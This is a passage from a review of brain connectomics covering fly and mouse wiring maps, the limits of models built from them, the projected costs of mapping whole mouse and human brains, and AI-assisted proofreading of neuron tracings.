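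Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, used both the map and Shiu's model to work out how flies stop walking. In experiments, they first used light to activate different neurons and found three types that make a fly halt: Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. None of the three connects directly to the neurons known to start walking. When they activated halting and walking neurons together in the model, they found that Foxglove and Bluebell inhibit different sets of descending neurons.

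The simulations drew attention to two descending neurons, oDN1 and BDN2. Activating either neuron with light made stationary flies walk, even after decapitation. Silencing BDN2 slowed walking flies, but silencing oDN1 did not. In recordings, BDN2's activity rose and fell with forward speed.

The model was less accurate for Brake, predicting that it would only partly suppress walking. In real flies, Brake stopped all walking, including backward walking. Sapkal and colleagues found that much of Brake's effect occurs in the nerve cord, which the model does not include. There, Brake increases resistance at the leg joints. Flies use this mechanism when they stop to groom, but when they stop to feed, they inhibit the walking commands in the brain instead.

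The experiments on headless flies also showed that some command neurons work through others. P9, a descending neuron, makes intact flies walk forwards and turn but did not do so in headless flies, so it seems to need other descending neurons that it activates in the brain. *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* describes this recruitment more generally. Its researchers used the map to choose neurons with very many or very few connections to other descending neurons, and tested their predictions on 14 more fly lines.

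### Local control of the body

The BANC map of a brain and nerve cord let researchers follow signals from sense organs to muscles. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* estimates how strongly any neuron could influence any other. The calculation feeds a steady signal into one neuron and passes it on through the network, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. A target neuron's score is the logarithm of its final activity plus a constant. The team calculated about 24 billion scores.

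The strongest influences on motor neurons and hormone-releasing cells mostly come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. For example, sensory neurons in the pharynx have the most influence on the neurons that move it. Ascending and descending neurons link these local loops and form groups associated with particular behaviours, such as walking, feeding and escape. Brain regions involved in learning and navigation influence the loops only weakly, so the team describes them as supervisors.

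This is an inference from anatomy, and the team warns that its scores do not demonstrate functional connections. The scores also ignore whether a connection excites or inhibits, so a strong influence could start a movement or prevent it. A low score also doesn't prove that a region has little control. In *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, who helped lead the project, says it is something of a mystery how the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections.

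### How laboratories use the map

In 2025, nine fly researchers described in The Transmitter's *One year of FlyWire* how the map had changed their work. Anita Devineni of Emory University, whose laboratory studies taste, said that students used to spend whole PhDs tracing a circuit before they could study its function, and can now look it up in a few clicks. The sensory neurons for taste were already well known, but the pathways that carry their signals through the brain were not. Researchers can now find those pathways with a few lines of code.

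The map has also changed how researchers choose experiments. They used to activate or silence neurons in large collections of genetically modified flies to see which ones affected a behaviour. Now they can start from one neuron with a known role, use the map to find the neurons connected to it, and test only flies in which they can activate or silence those neurons. One addiction researcher consults the map two or three times a week to find a neuron's inputs, outputs and likely neurotransmitter. Another has undergraduates use it to trace five circuits for smell.

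All nine work with connectomes, and some helped to build them, so they are not a neutral sample. They also gave no measurements of the time saved. But their examples are specific, and several stressed that they still need experiments to find out what a circuit does. Their wishes include data on electrical synapses, neuropeptides and gene activity. One laboratory wanted faster proofreading so that researchers could train individual flies and then map the relevant part of each one's brain.

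### Where the models fail

Neither of the 2024 models has an internal state such as hunger or thirst. In a real fly, hunger and thirst change how strongly taste neurons respond, but a user of Shiu's model sets the activity of those neurons by hand. The models also have no spontaneous activity that changes with the animal's condition, and their synapses do not change with experience.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested Shiu's parameters on another map, BANC, without changing them. They set success criteria in advance for 15 pathways with known roles, and seven passed. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. The sugar pathway passed, but only weakly. MN9 did not fire with stimulation at 100 Hz, the rate Shiu and colleagues had used to set the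 free parameter, and fired less than twice a second at 200 Hz. The response may be weak partly because fewer of BANC's synapses have an identified neuron on both sides.

Some failures had clear causes. In the simulation, the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, could not activate the motor neuron for the jump. In real flies the two are joined by gap junctions, which the map omits, and the pathway worked once Minnick and colleagues added a strong enough connection by hand. Some steering neurons had the expected kind of effect only when every neuron received random background input, because they work partly by reducing existing activity. But the same input pushed the response to sugar below its threshold for success, so adding random input is not a general solution.

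Smell was a bigger problem for the model. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, but in the model it activated 68%. Different odours also produced nearly the same pattern of activity. One cause was that the model treated APL, a large neuron that inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies, as excitatory. But silencing the main APL cell only reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to 61%. The researchers got a realistic response only after reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of the value based on the map.

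In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) added learning to Shiu's model and met a similar problem. All odours produced almost the same response until Asis reversed the sign of 44 neurons and made the connections to the Kenyon cells eight times stronger. Asis also had to supply the learning rule. Because the model cannot sense pain, Asis had to deliver punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly.

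With these additions, 30 punishments reduced the approach-promoting neurons' response to the punished odour from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz. A measure of avoidance changed only 13% as much for an unpunished odour. The map's wiring can thus distinguish at least two odours well enough for learning, but the ability to learn came from the additions. Learning fell by about half when Asis strengthened the connections sixfold instead of eightfold, so the result was also sensitive to the details of the additions.

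Liu shows that such choices can reverse a conclusion about the wiring. In a model of odour learning, Liu compared the real connections from Kenyon cells to their output neurons with shuffled ones. When each version used its best parameters, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher than the shuffled wiring on a test of memory accuracy. When Liu allowed only parameters consistent with recordings from flies, it scored 0.09 lower. The result depended mainly on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, and at that level the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Because real flies do learn, Liu attributes this failure to the model rather than the wiring. Other conclusions held in every comparison, including that separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve learning.

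Results can also depend on how the wiring data was produced. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, using four flies reconstructed by three groups. Differences caused by how the groups traced neurons and detected synapses could be as large as the differences between flies, and could make trained models of the circuit fail.

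## What have the large reconstructions of mouse, human and fish brains shown?

A fly's cell types often contain only a few neurons, which do much the same job in every fly, so a laboratory can use the map of one fly to interpret recordings from another. In a mammal's cortex, a single cell type contains a huge number of neurons that generally respond best to different stimuli. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers therefore need to record and map the same neurons in the same brain. The paper's dataset, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), combines both kinds of data for about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex.

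In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick's example of an impossible request was the wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the way all its neurons fire. Bae and colleagues describe their dataset, which closely matches Crick's example, as a first draft of it.

### Recording a piece of cortex, then slicing it

The work began at Baylor College of Medicine with a mouse whose excitatory neurons made a protein that glows when they are active. The mouse walked on a treadmill with its head held still and watched videos, mostly ten-second clips of films, sport and computer-generated scenes. In less than a week the team made 14 scans at different depths, which together covered an estimated 75,909 neurons.

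The team then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. People watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes took another six months to image the slices. The images came to 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes), about 19 times as much data as the images used for the FlyWire map. A group at Princeton aligned the images and segmented the cells.

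The block contains more than 200,000 cells, including 84,035 separately traced neurons, and 524 million synapses. The map is less complete than these totals suggest, because for many synapses it identifies the receiving neuron but not the sending one. The software did well on dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input. When it assigned an input synapse to a neuron, it was right 99% of the time. But it often lost track of axons, which are thinner. Correcting an axon took proofreaders 100 to 1,000 edits. By September 2024, they had corrected the axons of only 1,433 neurons, less than 2% of the total, and had not followed all of these to the end.

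Researchers also had to find each recorded neuron again in the electron microscope images, using cell bodies and blood vessels as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. An automatic method matched 37,364, but its matches agreed with the experts' only 83% of the time.

The recordings also leave out inhibitory neurons, because only excitatory ones made the glowing protein, and they are too slow to separate individual spikes. Bae and colleagues say that Crick's challenge will be met when the tracing is complete and most of the neurons have recordings that show single spikes.

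### How inhibitory neurons choose their targets

Inhibitory neurons make up little more than a tenth of the cortex's neurons but are very diverse. Earlier studies disagreed about whether these neurons connect to almost any excitatory neuron nearby or only to particular types. To find out, Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues proofread all 1,352 neurons in a column of the MICrONS block, making more than 46,000 edits (*Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, 2024). The column was 100 micrometres wide and ran from the surface of the cortex to the white matter beneath it.

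They sorted the inhibitory neurons by where they form synapses. Some mainly contact the cell body and nearby dendrites, where inhibition can most directly stop a neuron from firing. Others contact the outer dendrites, and some mostly contact other inhibitory neurons.

Many inhibitory neurons connected more often to certain types of excitatory neuron than to others that were mixed among them and just as easy to reach. Different kinds of inhibitory neuron also targeted the same excitatory type, with one contacting its cell bodies, for example, and another its outer dendrites. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues call these sets of inhibitory neurons "motif groups" and suggest that the cells in each group jointly control the activity of their targets.

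They also found a new kind of specialized neuron among the 29 that mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons. Of these, 21 targeted the cells that contact outer dendrites, as earlier work had suggested. The other eight targeted the cells that contact cell bodies, and together they reached 56 of the 58 such cells in the column. Their synapses onto these cells were typically 69% larger than their synapses onto other inhibitory neurons, so the pattern is unlikely to be a tracing error.

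Eight cells from one mouse are a small sample, and the researchers estimate that they traced only 50–75% of a typical inhibitory neuron's output synapses. Nobody recorded these neurons' activity, so the idea that motif groups act together is an inference from their anatomy.

### A digital twin of the visual cortex

The MICrONS recordings also went into a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how each recorded neuron would respond to any video. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built it from four parts:

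- One part uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what it saw.
- Another tracks running and pupil size, which reflect how alert the mouse is.
- A large central network, the core, turns the video and these behavioural signals into a set of visual features.
- A final layer predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one point in the visual field.

Each scan of the MICrONS mouse gave about 42 minutes of training data, too little to train a good core. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice, froze it, and fitted only the other three parts to the MICrONS mouse.

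They tested the twin on videos held back from training. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model could achieve with such noisy recordings. The median neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the scan. Models trained from scratch on a single scan scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

A harder test, on four other mice, used stimuli unlike anything in the training videos, such as drifting striped patches and flashing dots. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching ordinary video, the model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. Models without the shared core needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. Wang and colleagues also compared the edge angles that model neurons and real neurons preferred. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference was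 4 degrees.

A digital twin lets researchers keep experimenting on a mouse's visual system after they have sliced up its brain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than a live mouse could watch. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on predicted rather than measured responses. Earlier experiments partly addressed this problem by showing live mice the images that a model predicted would most excite a neuron and confirming that the neuron responded.

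By the definitions in the 2008 roadmap, the twin is a simulation, not an emulation. Wang and colleagues trained it without any data on wiring, and its core consists of standard machine-learning components. But the 512 weights fitted to each neuron contain some information about anatomy. From the weights alone, a simple classifier correctly predicted which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to 68% of the time, against 25% by chance. It correctly predicted which of 11 types the neuron was 32% of the time, against 9% by chance.

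### Do similar neurons connect to each other?

Earlier studies of small pieces of the visual cortex had found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. But these neurons might connect only because they lie close together. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the MICrONS map to test whether similar neurons connect more often than their proximity alone would explain.

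The researchers started with 148 neurons that had proofread axons and found 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them. They compared these partners with two control groups: neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse, and neurons in the same region that the axon never approached. They measured how similar two neurons were by correlating their responses to 250 video clips, as predicted by the digital twin.

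On average, the connected neurons were the most similar, followed by the near misses and then the others. So axons tend to run near the dendrites of similar neurons, and they are more likely to form synapses with similar neurons than with others within reach. Both effects appeared within and between visual areas.

The twin also let Ding and colleagues separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Neurons that responded to nearby places had axons and dendrites that ran close together over longer distances. After accounting for this, the researchers found that neurons were more likely to form a synapse if they responded to similar features, but generally not if they responded to nearby places.

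Using a model to measure similarity could have created a false pattern, but the main results also held with the recorded responses. In separate mice, the model's estimates of similarity were more accurate than estimates from recorded responses to six repeated clips, the number available in the MICrONS data.

The rule describes a tendency, and some of the effects are very small. Synapses between similar neurons were larger, for example, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The rule is too weak to reconstruct the wiring from the neurons' responses. Within the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, connected neurons did not prefer more similar angles than unconnected ones, although earlier studies had found that they do. Ding and colleagues think the block's location explains this, because most neurons in that part of the block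 already prefer similar angles.

To investigate what the rule might be for, they trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. It developed a similar pattern of connections, and deleting connections between similar units damaged its performance more than deleting random connections of the same strength. This suggests the pattern is useful for such tasks, but it doesn't show how the mouse's brain acquired it.

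### What a cubic millimetre leaves out

A neuron in the middle of the MICrONS block is less than a millimetre from the nearest edge, so its dendrites fit inside the block, but its axon may continue to the other side of the brain or down to the spinal cord. Some of the neuron types in the block are named after targets outside it, such as the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Bae and colleagues placed the block where four visual areas meet so that it would include at least some connections between areas.

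The same problem affects inputs. Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex through the thalamus, so they enter the block along axons whose cell bodies lie outside it. The images show where these axons form synapses, but not which cells they came from or what those cells were doing. Anyone simulating the block would have to invent much of its input. As of 2025, no electron microscopy dataset contained a complete area of a mammal's brain.

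The largest human sample, which Harvard and Google described in *Science* in May 2024, has the same limitation. ScienceBlog's *Harvard and Google Collaborate to Create Largest 3D Map of Human Brain* reports 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses and 1,400 terabytes of data. The sample is about one-millionth of the brain by volume, according to PopSci's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Only about 16,000 of the cells are neurons, and the first release included 104 proofread cells.

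The sample is a slab up to 3 millimetres long and 2 millimetres wide but only 0.15 millimetres thick. The slab spans every layer of the human cortex, which is thicker than a mouse's, but its shape cuts through many more of the neurons' branches. Its main novelty was showing human cortex at this scale with every synapse visible, which let researchers compare it with mouse cortex. It also revealed rare, strong connections in which one axon forms as many as 50 synapses on the same neuron, whereas most connected pairs share only one. The tissue came from an operation on a patient with epilepsy, and there are no recordings of its neurons' activity.

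The next step up in size is the mouse hippocampus, which is involved in memory and navigation and makes up 2–3% of the mouse brain, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding a team led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard to image 10 cubic millimetres of tissue and produce a connectome of the hippocampus and the areas around it. This map would let researchers follow signals through a whole structure instead of losing them at the edge of a block of tissue.

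NIH's grant summary, *BRAIN CONNECTS*, says that the images may exceed tens of petabytes and that a whole mouse brain is 50 times larger. At the MICrONS rate of about 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre, a whole brain would take about 1,000 petabytes. The grant runs from September 2023 to August 2028, and as of late 2026 the project has not yet released a finished connectome.

### Whole brains in larval zebrafish

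A zebrafish larva's entire brain is small enough to image, which avoids the problem of neurons being cut off at the edges of a sample. The larva is also transparent, so a microscope can record activity throughout its brain while it is alive. In June 2025 a group that included researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released an electron microscopy reconstruction of a whole larval brain. The release did not include a recording of whole-brain activity from the same fish.

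A smaller zebrafish study shows why it is useful to have both activity recordings and a wiring diagram. According to Bae and colleagues, Wanner and colleagues recorded responses to odours in part of the olfactory bulb, then traced almost all of its 1,003 neurons by hand. The 18,483 connections they measured helped explain how the circuit makes responses to different odours less alike. A wiring diagram alone would not have shown that the responses changed in this way.

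For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded activity across a zebrafish larva's whole brain, neuron by neuron, for about two hours while showing it a range of visual stimuli. They planned to reconstruct the wiring of the same brain, which would make this fish the first vertebrate with both its whole-brain activity and its wiring mapped. They published the recording first, along with a test in which a model receives a stretch of past activity and has to predict what each neuron does next.

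Some models in the test use a separate activity trace for each neuron. Others, including those in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), use the original three-dimensional video. The test is open to any method that predicts the activity of single neurons, so researchers could also use it to score a simulation built from the fish's connectome and see whether adding the wiring improves the forecasts.

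### A circuit that learns to ignore itself

The clearest explanation of learning that a vertebrate connectome has produced so far comes from another fish, the elephantnose fish of Africa. It finds prey in murky water by sensing electric fields, and it also emits electric pulses to scan its surroundings. These pulses interfere with its own sensors. A brain region called the electrosensory lobe learns to predict this interference and cancel it, so that unexpected signals stand out.

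Earlier experiments had shown that some cells in the lobe change their synapses quickly and others slowly, but not why the fish needs both. Perks, Petkova and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, mapped the circuit with electron microscopy and found that it always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. They then built a model from the wiring and earlier electrical recordings.

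In the model, the circuit forms predictions at several sites and keeps them accurate despite noise and changes in the fish's surroundings. Salomon Muller, one of the study's lead authors, explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* that fast cells adapt quickly but also pick up random noise, while slow cells provide stability and help cancel constant interference.

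Researchers could not have discovered this from the wiring without the earlier recordings. Decades of experiments on this circuit had given them a specific question to answer with the map. They observed the pairing in the anatomy, but have so far worked out its benefits mainly in the model.

The institute suggests the result could help AI developers, whose models often lose old skills when trained on new ones. The study shows how one circuit can keep learning a single kind of prediction, which is a much narrower problem.

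## What does it cost to map a brain, and how fast is the cost falling?

The largest synapse-level maps of mammalian brain tissue cover about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of a mouse brain. The main obstacle to a larger map is cost, most of which is labour. Many forecasts for mapping a whole mouse brain go back to *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome. Wellcome recommends a complete mouse map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and estimates that with existing technology, correcting errors in the automatic tracing would take about 100,000 person-years, roughly 3,000 times as much work as the FlyWire map took.

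Nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail to show its synapses, so all prices for a mouse connectome are forecasts extrapolated from much smaller pieces of tissue. Some secondary accounts wrongly imply that such imaging has been done, perhaps because light microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains at lower resolution.

### Where the money goes

In the first stage, preparation, technicians cut the preserved brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, because chemicals soak slowly into thick tissue and the equipment only takes small blocks. Cutting clean slabs gets harder as brains get bigger. Preparation matters mostly because it affects later costs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, defects such as missing slices are a primary cause of the errors that people must later correct by hand.

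An advanced electron microscope for imaging brain tissue costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again.

Mapping a brain also requires storing the images. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres contains 500 million billion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. With one byte per voxel, the images would fill 500 petabytes, which is Wellcome's figure. Two bytes per voxel would give the 1,000 petabytes that the MICrONS data imply. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that makes such images 128 times smaller without harming the tracing, so storage may be one of the easier problems, although compression doesn't reduce the computing needed to analyse the data.

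The tracing has to be almost perfect after alignment, segmentation and proofreading. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, an axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can disconnect everything beyond that point from the rest of the neuron.

Schons gives Wellcome's price estimates for imaging and proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing an alternative to electron microscopy, adapted its own breakdown from the same report. That breakdown includes $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation. The table combines these figures and divides them by the mouse's 70 million neurons. It does not list preparation or storage separately.

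| Stage | Whole mouse brain | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $11 |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $114–316 |

E11 Bio writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but by its own figures the share is between 86% and 95%. Those figures also include proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would total $14–30 billion instead of $7–21 billion.

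The threefold range in the cost of proofreading probably reflects uncertainty about the amount of work. If 100,000 person-years cost $7 billion, each proofreader costs $70,000 a year. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites the Wellcome report for a workload of at least 300,000 person-years, three times the figure on Wellcome's website. At $70,000 a year, 300,000 person-years would cost $21 billion.

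Proofreading costs depend as much on wages as on the workload. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion.

### The cost of a neuron since 1986

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. These are best estimates in 2025 dollars and cover each project from preparing the tissue to proofreading. They relied on experts' estimates for current costs. The zebrafish figure is less certain because proofreading of the fish brains was still under way when they published it.

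The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 over 39 years, halving about every five years. The total cost of mapping a brain did not fall, because researchers moved on to larger brains. At these prices, the worm's 300 neurons cost about $5 million and a zebrafish larva's 100,000 neurons would cost about $10 million.

The work needed to map a neuron also varies with the method and the species. When researchers traced fly neurons by hand, each took about 11 hours. With automatic segmentation, FlyWire needed 33 person-years of corrections, or less than half an hour per neuron. But mouse neurons are larger and more complicated. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting the local part of one axon in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour, and that a reconstruction service might charge a customer $500–1,000. This estimate comes from a private communication and applies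 to pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest neurons to trace.

Wellcome's lower estimate of 100,000 person-years, spread over 70 million neurons, is less than three hours per neuron. It can be right only if the typical mouse neuron is far easier to correct than a pyramidal cell. If every neuron took 40 hours, correcting them all would take 1.4 million person-years.

Better images and software are already reducing the time proofreading takes. In a newer, thinner block of mouse hippocampus, proofreaders corrected the axons of one type of pyramidal cell five times as efficiently. The same improvement in the cortex would reduce the cost of correcting an axon from $400 to about $80.

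### Faster microscopes

An ordinary scanning electron microscope moves a single beam across the tissue. Multi-beam microscopes split the beam to scan many small areas at once. In 2015 Zeiss produced one with 61 beams, and the most advanced machines now have 91.

Speeds are usually given in MHz, where 1 MHz is one million voxels per second. Each of the 91 beams can scan at about 40 MHz, so the whole machine reaches 3,600 MHz in short bursts. Over months of use, it averages only 100–200 MHz because of maintenance, sample changes and other interruptions. At 200 MHz, one machine would need 79 years to image the 500 million billion voxels of a mouse brain, so 20 machines would need about four years, or about eight at 100 MHz. Wellcome's estimate of 20 microscopes for about five years falls between the two.

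Under Wellcome's plan, imaging a mouse brain would take 100 microscope-years. At the MICrONS rate of about 2.5 microscope-years per cubic millimetre, it would take 1,250, though the comparison is approximate because the voxels differ in size. The ion-beam microscopes used for the male fly are slower still. Imaging it took more than seven microscope-years, and a fly's brain has less than one ten-thousandth of the volume of a mouse's.

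Wellcome's imaging budget of $200–300 million may be too low. Twenty microscopes running continuously for five years would provide about 876,000 hours of imaging, so the budget allows $230–340 per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running such a microscope costs $1,000–5,000 per hour, depending partly on how much of the time it is in use. At those rates, imaging would cost $0.9–4.4 billion. A dedicated centre that bought its own microscopes and kept them in use could probably come closer to Wellcome's figure.

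X-ray imaging could avoid much of the cutting, since X-rays can penetrate several millimetres of tissue. Researchers have used it to image individual synapses, but the method is much less developed and generally requires time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many other scientists also want to use.

### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Imaging, alignment and segmentation depend mainly on volume. Proofreading depends more on the number of neurons and how far they extend. Scaling Wellcome's figures in the simplest way gives these results:

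| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging time | 100 microscope-years | 240,000 microscope-years |
| Imaging cost | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $1.9 trillion |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |

The proofreading figure is probably too low, because it assumes that a human neuron takes no more work than a mouse neuron. The images would fill more than 2 million petabytes before compression, or roughly a seventh of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Even without any human proofreading, the other stages would cost more than $2 trillion at these rates, so a human connectome needs cheaper imaging as well as cheaper proofreading.

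### Automatic proofreading

The largest reported saving so far comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus described in 2025. A segmentation network first divides the images into fragments of neurons. The system then tries many ways of joining the fragments, and a separate network checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. This second network processes more of each neuron at once than the segmentation network does, so it can reject a join that looks right only from close up.

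The researchers tested PATHFINDER on a volume of mouse cortex in which people had corrected all the axons. It made about a tenth as many axon errors as the best earlier methods. They calculated that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues say this would transform the economics of connectomics if it holds for other datasets and types of microscope. The test used particularly good images, though.

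An 84-fold gain would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $83 million and $250 million. With the other costs unchanged, the whole map would cost about $1.1–1.4 billion, or $15–19 per neuron. Alignment and segmentation would then be the most expensive stage.

The errors that PATHFINDER leaves suggest a gain smaller than 84-fold. Rieger and colleagues report about 0.8 errors per millimetre of axon, and say that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of nerve fibre. If "several" means three, a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would contain about 1.2 billion errors. Correcting them all at FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit would take about 13,000 person-years, whereas dividing 300,000 person-years by 84 gives about 3,600. Mouse edits may be quicker than fly edits, and a useful map may not need every correction, but the 84-fold gain looks more like an upper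 limit than a typical result.

Rieger and colleagues then tried to improve PATHFINDER with artificial neuron shapes. The network that scores shapes is trained on correct and incorrect examples, but people had corrected only enough tissue to provide 1,795 axons for training. The researchers built a model, MoGen, that gradually turns a random cloud of points into the shape of a neuron fragment. They used it to generate 126 million examples of wrongly joined fragments, and drew 10% of the incorrect training examples from these.

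They added only incorrect examples because an imitation of a bad join is usually still a bad join even if it is flawed, while a flawed imitation of a healthy neuron would teach the network to accept errors. Replacing 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones worked best in their tests, and a network trained on synthetic examples alone did far worse.

The synthetic neurons reduced the remaining errors by 4.4%. Rieger and colleagues calculate that this would save 157 person-years for a whole mouse brain. They divide 300,000 person-years by 84 and take 4.4% of the result. If they started from the 100,000 person-years on Wellcome's website instead, the saving would be about 52. In a post about the work, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) say that reconstructing whole mammalian brains "remains far out of reach".

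Other tools have produced smaller savings. In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues trained a model on earlier corrections and used it to attach loose fragments to neurons in the male fly map. The automatic joins were equivalent to about four person-years of proofreading, on a map that took 44. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tool that cut manual proofreading time by a third on one dataset without needing training on corrected neurons.

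### Can general AI models do the proofreading?

Researchers have also tested whether AI models that were not built for connectomics can correct the tracing. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on pictures of traced neurons from the fly and mouse maps. The models had to identify what each segment was, choose how to repair a broken neuron and detect neurons that had been wrongly joined. The best models did worse than experts. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor that contains more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders from maps of four species.

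*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on the second benchmark. Each model saw electron microscope images of one site and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether two coloured segments belong to the same neuron. Guessing would score 50%. On mouse and fly neurons, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% to 73% without examples and 62% to 76% with four examples.

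Smaller open models did much better after training on the expert decisions. On the full benchmark, they scored about 94–95% at recognising broken neurons and about 90% at recognising wrongly joined ones. This was no better than a conventional image-recognition network trained on the same data. But when Li and colleagues trained models only on mouse and fly data and tested them on wrongly joined human neurons, the best general model scored 77% and the best specialist 67%.

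These scores do not translate directly into savings. The benchmark gives the model the location of each possible error, but a proofreader also has to find it. Even at 95% accuracy, a model that made 3 million decisions, as many as the edits in FlyWire, would make about 150,000 mistakes. The models could still save a lot of work if they handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to people.

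### Barcodes made of protein

E11 Bio's PRISM method is designed to make tracing errors easier to detect. Viruses carry genes for marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins. Researchers then stain the tissue for one group of markers at a time. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if a damaged slice separates them. Software can use the combinations as barcodes to join pieces of a neuron or to find places where it has mistakenly joined two neurons.

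The barcodes do not have to be unique. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations. A mouse has twice as many neurons, but a shared barcode is a problem only if software could plausibly confuse the two neurons, and their positions usually rule that out. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even in a human brain, only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

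Getting the markers into every neuron is harder. One of the better viruses, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The markers also have to spread evenly through each neuron, or the far end of an axon will appear to have a different barcode from the cell body.

*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus in which barcodes made tracing more accurate for the neurons that carried them. This supports the idea of using barcodes to trace neurons, but it does not show that the method can label nearly all the neurons in a brain, which a complete connectome would require.

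### Mapping with light

PRISM uses expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can show much finer detail. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show where particular molecules are. Until recently, though, nobody had used one to trace all the neurons in a piece of mammalian brain and find their synapses.

Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues achieved this with a method called LICONN, described in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They embedded mouse brain tissue in three interlocking gels, two of which swell in water, and expanded it about 16 times in each direction. They stained its proteins and imaged it with a standard confocal microscope. They could distinguish details as small as about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep. To segment the images, they used flood-filling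 networks, as Google does for electron microscope images.

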